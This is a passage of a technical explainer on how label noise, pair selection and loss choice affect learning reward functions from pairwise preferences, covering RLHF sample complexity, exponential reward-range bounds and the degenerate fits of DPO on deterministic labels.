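Engineers face a similar problem in one-bit compressed sensing, where they reconstruct a hidden list of numbers from measurements that record only a plus or a minus. Plan's *Structured-signal recovery from single-bit measurements* reviews what such measurements can determine. Each measurement is the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, much as a preference label is the sign of a weighted sum of feature differences. If the weights vary enough across measurements, noise-free signs determine the ratios between the hidden numbers as accurately as desired, but not their scale.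 With logistic noise, a learner that knows the link function can also recover the scale.

Plan also describes a method that estimates only the ratios, without requiring a known link function. Its guarantee improves as the hidden numbers grow relative to the noise. So for rewards built from richly varied features, noise may be needed only to estimate the scale, and more reliable labels may be better for everything else.

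This does not hold if the measurements are too alike. Suppose the options have two features, and any two options differ by exactly 1 on each, in either direction. If the weights are 1 and 0.9, the first feature always decides which option is better, as it would with weights of 1 and 0. It is therefore impossible to tell from noise-free labels whether the second feature matters. But a labeller with β = 1 and weights of 1 and 0.9 would pick the better option 87% of the time when the features agree and 52% of the time when they conflict. With weights of 1 and 0, the rate would be 73% in both cases.

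*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies another problem in which noise provides more than the scale. For example, a table might have a row for each user and a column for each film. Each cell holds a hidden score for how much the user likes the film, but the learner sees only a thumbs up or down, and only for some cells. The learner assumes that the table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, each score is a number for the user multiplied by a number for the film. Without noise, the thumb depends only on the signs of those two numbers, so the learner can't determine their sizes even if it sees every cell's thumb.

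Random noise makes the problem solvable if it affects the scores before they become thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels. Similar cells with scores near zero then get a mix of labels, while scores far from zero rarely change sign. Davenport and colleagues call this "dithering", and it works like the random error that let a simple on-off sensor measure a room's temperature. One label per cell is enough because the table's structure lets the learner pool labels across cells.

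They prove a limit on the average squared error of their method. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, the limit is proportional to

(1 + s) × e^(1/(2s²)).

| Standard deviation of the noise | Relative size of the error limit |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 11 |

These are guarantees, so the actual errors may be much smaller, but Davenport and colleagues also prove that some exponential penalty for too little noise is unavoidable. They found the same pattern in simulations on 15 tables of 500 rows and 500 columns, with 15% of the cells revealed. The average error was large when there was very little noise or a great deal, and smaller in between. They also prove that when the noise is about as large as the scores, a thumb gives almost as much information as the noisy score would.

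They also tried the method on real film ratings. They reduced 95,000 ratings on a five-point scale to "above average" or "below average", then predicted whether another 5,000 ratings would be above or below average. The method was right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a standard method that used the full ratings. One possible reason is that the standard method is fitted to match a rating of 5 exactly, although the user may have liked the film far more than the scale could express. This test cannot show whether the method estimated the sizes of the users' true scores correctly, because those scores are unknown.

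### Uncertain decisions by reliable people

A person who never makes random mistakes can still reveal how much things matter to them by making decisions under uncertainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c, and failing to treat a heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) for treating the patient and (1 − c)q for not treating. Treating has the lower expected loss whenever q is above c.

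The doctor's decisions therefore switch at q = c, so we can use the switching point to work out how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If a doctor starts treating patients at a probability of 10%, a missed heart attack must be nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But if the tests always show whether a patient is having a heart attack, every sensible doctor makes the same decisions, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of such decisions is enough to learn c.

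When there is uncertainty, the number of decisions the learner must observe is at most

ln(2/δ)/(p_c × ε),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in c, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and p_c measures how common cases are near the switching point. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and about 370 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the number rises to 3,700. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

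Halving the error in the estimate of c takes twice as many of these decisions, whereas halving the standard error of a gap estimated from noisy labels takes four times as many labels. The error shrinks faster because each decision by a consistent doctor puts a firm limit on c, and the limits get closer together as more borderline cases arrive. The uncertainty is in the patient's condition, not the doctor's choice, so these decisions are more like the earlier comparisons between B and a gamble on A or C than like noisy labels.

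The learner can recover c from the same number of decisions even if the doctor uses only some of the available evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate, provided the learner knows which evidence the doctor uses and cases near the switching point are equally common. If the learner doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In all these cases the learner must know the true probabilities, and the doctor must minimise expected cost. If the doctor consistently overestimated the risk of a heart attack, the learner would overestimate how bad the doctor considers a missed one.

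### Choosing the pairs instead

Developers rarely have a range of labellers whose reliability they know, but they can usually choose which pairs to label, which can have much the same effect. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by an unknown positive weight w. A pair that differs by d on the feature has a reward gap of wd, and one label on it gives β²d²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about w. For a given labeller, this is highest when βwd is about 2.4, so the most informative pairs are again those where the labeller chooses the better option 92% of the time.

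The best win rate changes when there is another parameter to estimate. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) considers logistic regression with an unknown slope and intercept. The best design splits the observations between points with an 82% probability of success and points with an 18% probability. This would suit a developer who has pairs with known gaps and wants to estimate both a labeller's β and a constant bias, such as a tendency to pick the first answer shown.

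Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply Fisher information to reward models for language models. They argue that good comparisons combine a large difference in features with a moderate gap in reward. As they put it, a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. In the single-feature case, pairs with preference probabilities closest to 50% also reveal almost nothing about the feature's weight, because they hardly differ on that feature.

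They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and two datasets, with existing reward models in place of human labellers. The methods based on Fisher information were more accurate and more stable than the rest, which included choosing the pairs closest to 50% and choosing those with the largest predicted gaps. The tests measured how well the trained model ranked answers and how good its top choice was, so they show that these methods help the model learn the order of rewards, but not necessarily their size.

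Another approach is to choose the question whose answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty most. Suppose the learner considers two sets of rewards for A, B and C equally likely: 2, 1.5 and 0, or 2, 0.1 and 0. A deterministic label on A and B provides no information about which set is right, because A has the higher reward in both. A label from a labeller with β = 1 provides 0.06 bits on average, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the right set. This rises to 0.10 bits at β = 2 and falls to 0.003 at β = 10. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses expected information gain to choose comparisons for reward models. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it for robots, and gives each feature its own β in each question. A β of 0 means the person ignored that feature when answering, so the learner draws no conclusion about its weight.

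*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses labellers and conversations together, and accounts for a labeller being more reliable on some subjects than on others. In its experiments, this worked better than choosing only one of the two or choosing at random.

All these methods depend on a correct model of the labeller's errors. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated two kinds of noise. When people weighed up the options consistently and noise affected only their final answers, choosing questions actively worked better than choosing them at random. Most of this advantage disappeared when the weights people gave to different considerations varied from one answer to the next.

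Choosing the pairs that seem most informative can also make a labeller's bias more harmful, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows for AI judges. Suppose a judge favours long answers, but in the full dataset this helps good answers as often as bad ones. The errors may then largely cancel out. If the learner selects an unusual set of pairs, the errors may no longer cancel, and the learner may treat the judge's preference for length as a real difference in reward.

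## How many labels it takes to learn a reward function

Noise can help a learner measure the reward gap in a single pair, but fitting a reward function with many features takes many different pairs. If enough of those pairs are nearly tied, more reliable labels reduce the number needed.

### Finding the direction of the weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Doubling every weight doesn't change which option is better, so the learner only needs the direction of the weight vector to rank options. Let ε be the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors after both are scaled to length 1. If ε is 0.1, the vectors are just under 6 degrees apart, and the two reward functions rank the options differently in roughly 3% of random pairs.

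Hsu and Mazumdar (2024), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, worked out how many labels this takes. Their labeller follows the sigmoid. The two options in a pair differ on each feature by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the reward gaps also have a standard deviation of 1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is

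- d/(β²ε²) if β is below 1
- d/(βε²) if β is between 1 and 1/ε
- d/ε if β is above 1/ε.

With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, ignoring the constants and logarithms, the formulas give these figures:

| β | Labels that favour the worse option | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 33% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1,000 |
| Deterministic | 0% | 1,000 |

The difference grows with the precision required. At ε = 0.01, a labeller with β = 1 would have to give 1,000,000 labels, while a deterministic labeller would have to give 10,000.

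These figures are useful for comparing noise levels but not for deciding how many labels to collect, because the constants could be large or small. At β = 1, for example, Hsu and Mazumdar's proof rules out success with fewer than about 210 labels, far below 10,000.

The proof for deterministic labels counts the possible sets of labels. On n pairs, reward functions with d weights can produce at most 2(en/(d − 1))^(d−1) different sets, where e is about 2.72. There are at least (1/(2ε))^(d−1) directions far enough apart that the learner has to distinguish them, and each needs its own set of labels. The number of pairs must therefore grow in proportion to d/ε. The proof for noisy labels compares the information the learner needs, which is proportional to d, with the information one label can provide, which is proportional to β²ε² when β is small and βε² when it is larger.

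### Why nearly tied pairs matter

When β is large, a label carries almost no information about a reward gap larger than a few times 1/β. The share of pairs with smaller gaps is proportional to 1/β, but each of their labels provides information proportional to β². The average information per label therefore grows in proportion to β, so the number of labels needed falls as d/(βε²). When β is below 1, the labeller is unsure about nearly every pair, so the average grows in proportion to β² instead.

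Making the labeller more reliable stops helping at β = 1/ε. At that point, the pairs that the labeller might get wrong are no more common than the pairs on which the true and estimated reward functions disagree, so further gains in reliability change few of the labels that matter.

The nearly tied pairs show where the boundary between "better" and "worse" lies, but they reveal little about the overall scale of the rewards. If a gap is almost zero, doubling it hardly changes the win rate. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, proved that with n labels the best achievable error in β, which here represents the whole scale, is proportional to √(β³/n). The error in the direction is proportional to √(d/(βn)). With 100 features and 100,000 labels, and ignoring constants, this gives:

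| β | Error in direction | Error in scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.003 | 3% |

More reliable labels make the sizes of reward gaps harder to measure, as they do for a single pair, but here only the overall scale of the weights becomes harder to estimate. Estimates of the ratios between the weights, which determine how one reward gap compares with another, become more accurate.

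The usual maximum-likelihood fit also tends to overestimate the scale. The overestimate would be about 4% in the last row of the table, by Chen and Mazumdar's formula. They remove it by estimating the direction, the scale and the correction from separate parts of the data.

With a poor fitting method, more reliable labels may not reduce the number needed. The simplest method subtracts the rejected option's features from the chosen option's, adds up the differences over all pairs and uses the direction of the total. Hsu and Mazumdar note that its guarantee still requires d/ε² labels however far β rises above 1, which in the example means 10,000 even for deterministic labels. They achieved the better rates with other methods and left open whether ordinary maximum likelihood could match them. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) proved in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood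 estimator in logistic regression* that it can if the number of labels is at least a constant times βd. With far fewer, some set of weights usually fits every label, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is no longer finite.

Chardon and colleagues also show that these results depend heavily on the pairs being compared. Normally distributed differences are favourable because they produce many near ties. If the only assumption is that very large differences are rare, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with β.

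Suppose again that the options differ by 1 on each feature, in either direction, now with 100 features. If all the weight is on one feature, every reward gap has the same size, and a labeller with β = 10 makes a mistake only about once in 22,000 labels. If the weight is spread evenly over all 100 features, the differences often cancel out, and 8% of pairs are exact ties. Chardon and colleagues found that, for features of this kind, maximum likelihood performs as it does with normally distributed differences up to a certain β. That limit is about √d for some directions of the weights, but only a small constant for others.

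### Why the reward range can matter exponentially

Theoretical work on RLHF usually assumes only that all rewards lie within a range of width R, in units where β = 1. It doesn't assume that near ties are common, so its bounds on the number of labels cover the worst case and often grow like e^R.

The exponential comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, which also make a large gap hard to measure in a single pair. For small errors,

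error in reward gap ≈ error in win probability / [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))].

The denominator is the slope of the sigmoid. It is 0.25 for a tie but only about e^(−10), or 0.000045, for a gap of 10.

Some proofs avoid the problem by assuming a narrow range of rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes all rewards are between 0 and 1, which keeps the slope above 1/(2e), or about 0.18, and turns the exponential into a constant. But under this assumption the best possible answer beats the worst only 73% of the time, which is unrealistic for a question with one correct answer.

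Bounds that grow like e^R, where R is the reward range, come from trying to estimate reward gaps even for pairs whose outcome is almost certain. Ranking the options doesn't require those estimates. Deterministic labels are equivalent to an infinite R, so these bounds imply that no number of them is enough to estimate the gaps, but they are still the best labels for finding the direction of the weights.

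### Changing the comparison partner

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential scaling is a weakness of the training methods as well as the proofs. They study online RLHF, in which labellers compare answers that the model writes during training. Each new answer must be compared with another, which some methods take from the starting model.

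Suppose the starting model's answers have a reward of 0, a good answer has a reward of 8 and the best answer has a reward of 10. At β = 1, the good answer beats the starting model's answer 99.97% of the time, and the best answer beats it 99.995% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 20,000 comparisons for each answer. If both are instead compared with an answer that has a reward of 8, the rates are 50% and 88%, and a dozen or so comparisons for each are enough. The choice of what to compare against matters even more with deterministic labels, because both answers always beat the starting model's answer. Those comparisons can never show which of the two is better, but a single direct comparison between them does.

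Earlier methods encourage the model to explore by adding a bonus for answers whose rewards might be high. The SE-POPO algorithm instead bases the bonus on the probability of beating the partner, which the labels measure directly. It also replaces the partner in stages. In each stage, it trains a new model against a fixed partner, then uses that model as the partner for the next stage.

The key step in the proof is an inequality for comparing any answer y with the best answer, y\*. If y is better than the partner by no more than 1, then

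r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20R × [P(y\* beats partner) − P(y beats partner)].

A small shortfall in win rate then guarantees a fairly small shortfall in reward, with a factor of 20R in place of the exponential.

The starting model may be too weak for the inequality to be useful, but it can still serve as the partner for one stage. The best answer beats the starting model's answer almost every time, so a new model that nearly matches that win rate must win much more than half the time. The new model's answers are then better than the partner's by at least a constant amount. Repeating this about R times produces a partner that is good enough.

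The resulting bound on the number of labels grows like dR⁷ divided by the square of the acceptable shortfall in reward. This answers an open question, since earlier researchers had suspected that exponential growth in R was unavoidable. The bound is less useful as a practical guarantee because, ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than e^R for every reward range R from 2 to about 21. At R = 21, a labeller would misjudge the widest gap in reward only about once in a billion comparisons.

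Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model as the labeller. They compared it with repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO, whose bonus is based on reward. The results after three rounds were as follows.

| Measure | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
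| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 score with a different judge | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench score with a different judge | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO came first on all four measures, but its lead was small on the two that used the same judge as training. Its answers were slightly longer than the other methods' answers, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the exploration bonus.

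Another experiment tested the choice of partner by itself, running DPO once with both answers from the current model and once with one answer from the current model and one from the starting model. After three rounds, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. Their average rewards differed much more, at −0.02 for the first and −2.63 for the second. (The table for this experiment swaps these two rewards, but the main results and the discussion support this order.) The win rates are close because nearly any improved model beats the starting model, which is the same problem that the weak partner causes in training.

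In a later paper, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report win rates on held-out prompts of 72.5% for DPO, 72.9% for XPO and 73.2% for Chen and colleagues' method. Each has a margin of error of more than half a point, so the advantage of Chen and colleagues' method over XPO could be chance. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also repeated the partner experiment with their own method, and the average reward was again much higher when both answers came from the current model (0.21 against −2.63). However, the −2.63 is identical to the figure in the earlier paper, so the two results may not be fully independent.

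Zhang and colleagues' method, DEPO, adds a bonus for comparisons unlike those already collected, and it raised the win rate on held-out prompts to 74.1%. Its theoretical guarantee still contains an exponential, e^(O(S)), where S is the maximum length of the weight vector. The exponential again comes from the flat part of the sigmoid, where the slope could be as low as about e^(−S). The paper improves other parts of the theory, but not how it depends on the reward range.

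### How much better the chosen answers get

Developers usually care more about the quality of the answers a reward model helps choose than about the accuracy of its weights. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how answer quality grows with the number of labels, M, for both deterministic and noisy labels.

In the theoretical model, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The trained policy can have a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Generating N answers and keeping the best one gives a KL divergence of about (ln N) − 1. The gain is the average reward of the chosen answers minus the starting policy's average reward, in standard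 deviations of the reward.

Theorem 2 covers deterministic labels and Theorem 3 covers labels that follow the sigmoid. Both give the same upper limit:

gain ≤ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K exists because a policy can improve only so much by moving a given distance from its starting point. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The learner has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Even exact scores for all the compared answers would not raise this limit, so the cardinal information in noisy labels cannot raise it either.

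Both theorems also show that a suitable choice of pairs, starting policy and reward model can achieve a gain of at least

c × √(min{K, ln(p√(2M))}),

provided p√(2M) is at least 4. For deterministic labels, c is a fixed constant. For noisy labels, it depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of the rewards. The proof takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair of them once. Deterministic labels then give the complete order. Noisy labels give each answer a score, the share of comparisons it won, and the highest-scoring answer is close to the best if there are enough comparisons.

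A corollary shows that when M and K are very large, the achievable gain approaches at least √(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) for both kinds of label. This is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, so for any fixed noise level the gain grows like √(min{ln M, K}), as it does without noise.

The upper limit grows very slowly with the number of labels, M. If every answer is relevant, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises it only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. By this formula, the K worth training to grows like ln(pM), so doubling the number of labels justifies raising K by only about 0.7. Training much further than the labels support risks overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true reward falls.

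The theorem for noisy labels gives little information about datasets of realistic size. If β = 1 and rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the proof's upper bound on the reward lost to noise falls below one standard deviation only after about 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The actual loss would be much smaller. With 300,000 labels, the method in the proof compares 775 answers with one another, and the loss is a few hundredths of a standard deviation by a rough calculation.

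Aouad and colleagues then tested the growth formula on language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 answers from a smaller model and divided them into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. One set of labels always favoured the answer with the higher true reward. They drew the other set from the sigmoid with β = 1, sampling each pair's label only once. The two sets differed on 33.6% of the pairs.

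They trained reward models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on each set, and a 4-billion-parameter model on the deterministic labels only. At the two smaller sizes, the deterministic and noisy runs began from the same model and used the same pairs in the same order, so only the labels differed. At ten points between 600 and 300,000 labels, they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest true reward at any number of answers, then checked which formula best described its growth with M. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each formula explains.

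| Reward model | Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | deterministic | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |

With deterministic labels, √(ln M) explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The results were similar when picking the best answer was replaced with a gradual shift towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

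The reward clearly grows much more slowly than √M for both kinds of label. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the smallest model, the difference between them was not statistically significant with either kind of label, but the results for the larger models trained on deterministic labels did fit √(ln M) better. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noisy results fit less closely because it takes more labels to average out the noise.

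These fits describe the shape of each curve but not its height, so the rewards could differ greatly even if both curves fit equally well. Hsu and Mazumdar's formulas give a rough estimate of the difference. The error rate of 33.6% is close to the 33% for β = 1 in the first table, where a noisy label was about a tenth as informative as a deterministic one. If the same were true here, 300,000 noisy labels would be as informative as about 30,000 deterministic ones. Because the reward grows like √(ln M), the noise would reduce the gain by only about 10%.

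That estimate applies to choosing among answers to the same prompt, which requires only their order. It also depends on labelling errors being independent and following the sigmoid, because such errors average out as labels accumulate. If labellers share a bias towards long or confident answers, more labels will reproduce that bias.

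## Fitting a sigmoid model to deterministic labels

Developers often use the logistic loss on labels that contain no noise. Christiano and colleagues did so with their simulated labeller, and others do so when training on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Deterministic labels give only the order of the rewards, but a model trained with this loss still assigns rewards with numerical gaps between them, and those gaps keep growing for as long as training continues.

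### Why no finite fit exists

Let g be A's fitted reward minus B's. A label that favours A adds −log σ(g) to the loss, which is 0.47 at g = 0.5, 0.0067 at g = 5 and 0.000045 at g = 10. If every label favours A, increasing g always lowers the loss, so no finite g minimises it. If the labeller picks B once in 100 comparisons, increasing g raises the loss from that one label, and the total loss is lowest at g = ln 99, or about 4.6.

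In 1957, L. R. Ford worked out when the Bradley-Terry model has exactly one best fit for any number of options, apart from a constant added to every reward. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) restates the condition. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other.

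Deterministic labels on options with different rewards never meet this condition, because the best option never loses. If A, the best option, is in one group and B and C are in the other, adding 1 to A's fitted reward makes both of A's wins more probable and doesn't affect the comparison of B with C. This improves the fit, and so does each further increase of 1.

A single win for a worse answer can make every fitted reward gap finite, depending on which pair it occurs in. Suppose a labeller compares each pair of answers A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, ten times, and the better answer wins all but one of the 30 comparisons. If the exception is a win for C over A, the wins form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the best fit has a gap of 2.3 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. If the exception is a win for B over A, the gap between A and B is 2.2,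 but C has never won, so its fitted reward falls without limit.

Replacing the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve does not help, since that curve also approaches 100% without reaching it. Allowing ties changes the condition. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition for a wide class of models with "equal" as a third answer, including versions based on both curves.

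### What the size of the fitted gaps measures

Training always stops at some point, so real reward models have finite gaps. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show what those gaps depend on when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let xₙ be the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's in pair n. The data are separable if some weights w make w·xₙ positive for every pair, as the true weights do when the labels are deterministic. After t steps of gradient descent on the logistic loss, the weights are

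w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector for which ŵ·xₙ is at least 1 for every pair. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of ŵ. This is the widest-margin direction: among all weight vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest reward gap in the data as large as possible.

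A pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly like e^(−gap), so late in training the pairs with the smallest gaps supply nearly all of the gradient. Each step then mainly widens those gaps.

The theorem also applies to a table of rewards, in which each answer has its own weight. Suppose the data contain one label for each pair of the answers A, B and C, all the rewards start at zero, and the learning rate is 1.

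| Steps | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.0002 |

The true reward gaps are 0.5 between A and B and 1.5 between B and C. Training ten times as long adds 2.3 to both fitted gaps, which stay equal because equal spacing gives the widest margin for three ranked answers. An agent that used the fitted rewards would give up B for a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, although B is truly worth 1.5 more than C and the gamble only 1.2 more. Extra copies of one label would shift the gaps by a fixed amount, which would eventually become negligible as the gaps kept growing.

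Regularisation makes the best fit finite, but the scale of the rewards then depends on the penalty's strength. If a developer adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss, both gaps settle at 1.8 for λ = 0.1, at 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and at 5.2 for λ = 0.001.

Equal spacing is an extreme case, because three labels provide so little information. With enough varied pairs, deterministic labels determine the ratios between the weights, so the widest-margin direction is close to the true one and only the overall scale is arbitrary.

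The direction converges far more slowly than the loss: its error usually falls in proportion to 1/ln t, while the loss generally falls in proportion to 1/t. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why training can remain useful long after a model fits every label, even while its held-out loss rises. When all the weights grow by the same factor, the loss increases on any held-out pair the model orders wrongly, even though the ranking hasn't changed. A developer who watches only the held-out loss may therefore stop training before the ranking is at its best.

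These results apply to linear models trained by plain gradient descent and extend to some restricted cases in deep networks. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, leads to a different direction. Reward models are usually deep networks trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, so the widest-margin result is only a rough guide to which gaps they will learn.

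### Noisy labels that look deterministic

The same thing can happen when the labeller is noisy but the dataset is small. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that people prefer to another 80% of the time. Five labels on that pair will all favour the better answer about a third of the time. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so they can't show any disagreement about a pair.

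Whether this matters depends on how flexible the model is. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 questions with one label each, 622 labels favoured the A-like answer, and a network that represented all the pairs alike inferred a gap of 0.5. A network with enough capacity to memorise every question can instead fit each label separately. Its loss then falls towards zero as it widens the gap in favour of the A-like answer on 622 questions and the other answer on 378, so it treats every label as certain, including the mistaken ones.

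### From the fitted gap to the policy

As described earlier, RLHF penalises a policy π for moving away from its starting point, π_ref. In full, the objective is

average r − τ × KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The best policy is the one given earlier:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes τ ln Z − τ × KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*.

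For two answers that start out equally likely, the best policy gives A with probability σ(Δ/τ).

| Reward gap between A and B | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 99.3% | 62% | 51% |
| 5 | practically 100% | 99.3% | 62% |
| infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising τ from 1 to 10 corrects for a fitted gap of 5 that should be 0.5, but it corrects the whole policy only if every gap is too large by the same factor. Suppose the fitted gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 5, but the true gaps are 0.5 and 1.5. At τ = 10, the policy correctly favours A over B by 62% to 38%, but it also favours B over C by 62% to 38%, when the true rewards at τ = 1 would make it 82% to 18%. Changing τ has no effect on an infinite gap.

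Always giving A is fine if A is better. The KL penalty is meant to protect against errors in the learned reward, such as when a pair's only label was a mistake, but it can't do so when the reward gap is infinite.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF mostly avoids this problem because developers regularise its reward models, which leaves them underfitted. The reward gaps therefore stay finite, and τ keeps its effect.

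### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy directly on the labels by using the formula for the best policy in reverse. As in Kallus's method, any policy π implies a reward gap between A and B. This implied gap is τh, where

h = ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The unknown Z cancels because it is the same for both answers. DPO puts the implied gap into the logistic loss:

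loss = −Σ log σ(τh).

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences with finite rewards, minimising this loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising against it. If the labels never conflict, τh grows without limit, just as a fitted reward gap does. But h, unlike a reward gap, is a property of the policy, so the policy's odds of A over B also grow without limit.

RLHF applies τ after reward-model training has fixed the gap. DPO includes τ in the loss, where it affects how fast h grows but not where it ends up. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and training stops when the implied gap is 5. The odds of A over B are then e^0.5, or 1.6 to 1, at τ = 10, and e^5, or 148 to 1, at τ = 1. With further training, both odds grow without bound.

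Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with a policy that chooses among three answers. Their data had one label for each pair, and the labels ranked the answers consistently. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. At every τ they tried, the DPO policy ended up always giving the top-ranked answer.

They also warn of a failure they expect to be more common. An answer that has never won ends up with a probability of zero, whatever τ is, and in a small dataset many answers will have appeared only once and lost. Their experiment on this is hard to interpret because the dataset they print contains no comparison involving the answer whose probability is supposed to fall.

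### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the minimum of this loss, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any τ above zero, minimising the loss makes the ratio in every pair infinite. A corollary shows that the resulting policies give every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer some probability above zero, but can put the remaining probability on any answers that were not rejected, including ones that nobody has labelled.

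For example, suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for A, B and an unlabelled answer D, and the only label prefers A to B. At τ = 1, these two policies have the same loss:

| Policy | A | B | D | Odds of A over B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66.6% | 0.07% | 33.3% | 1,000 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 | 0.001 |

The second policy almost never gives the answer that the labeller chose. If D is gibberish, nothing in the DPO loss counts against it.

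The assumptions are somewhat realistic because, as Fisch and colleagues point out, a typical dataset has one or a few labels per pair, and the policy may have billions of parameters. But the corollary shows only that the bad policies are among the best fits, not that training will find one.

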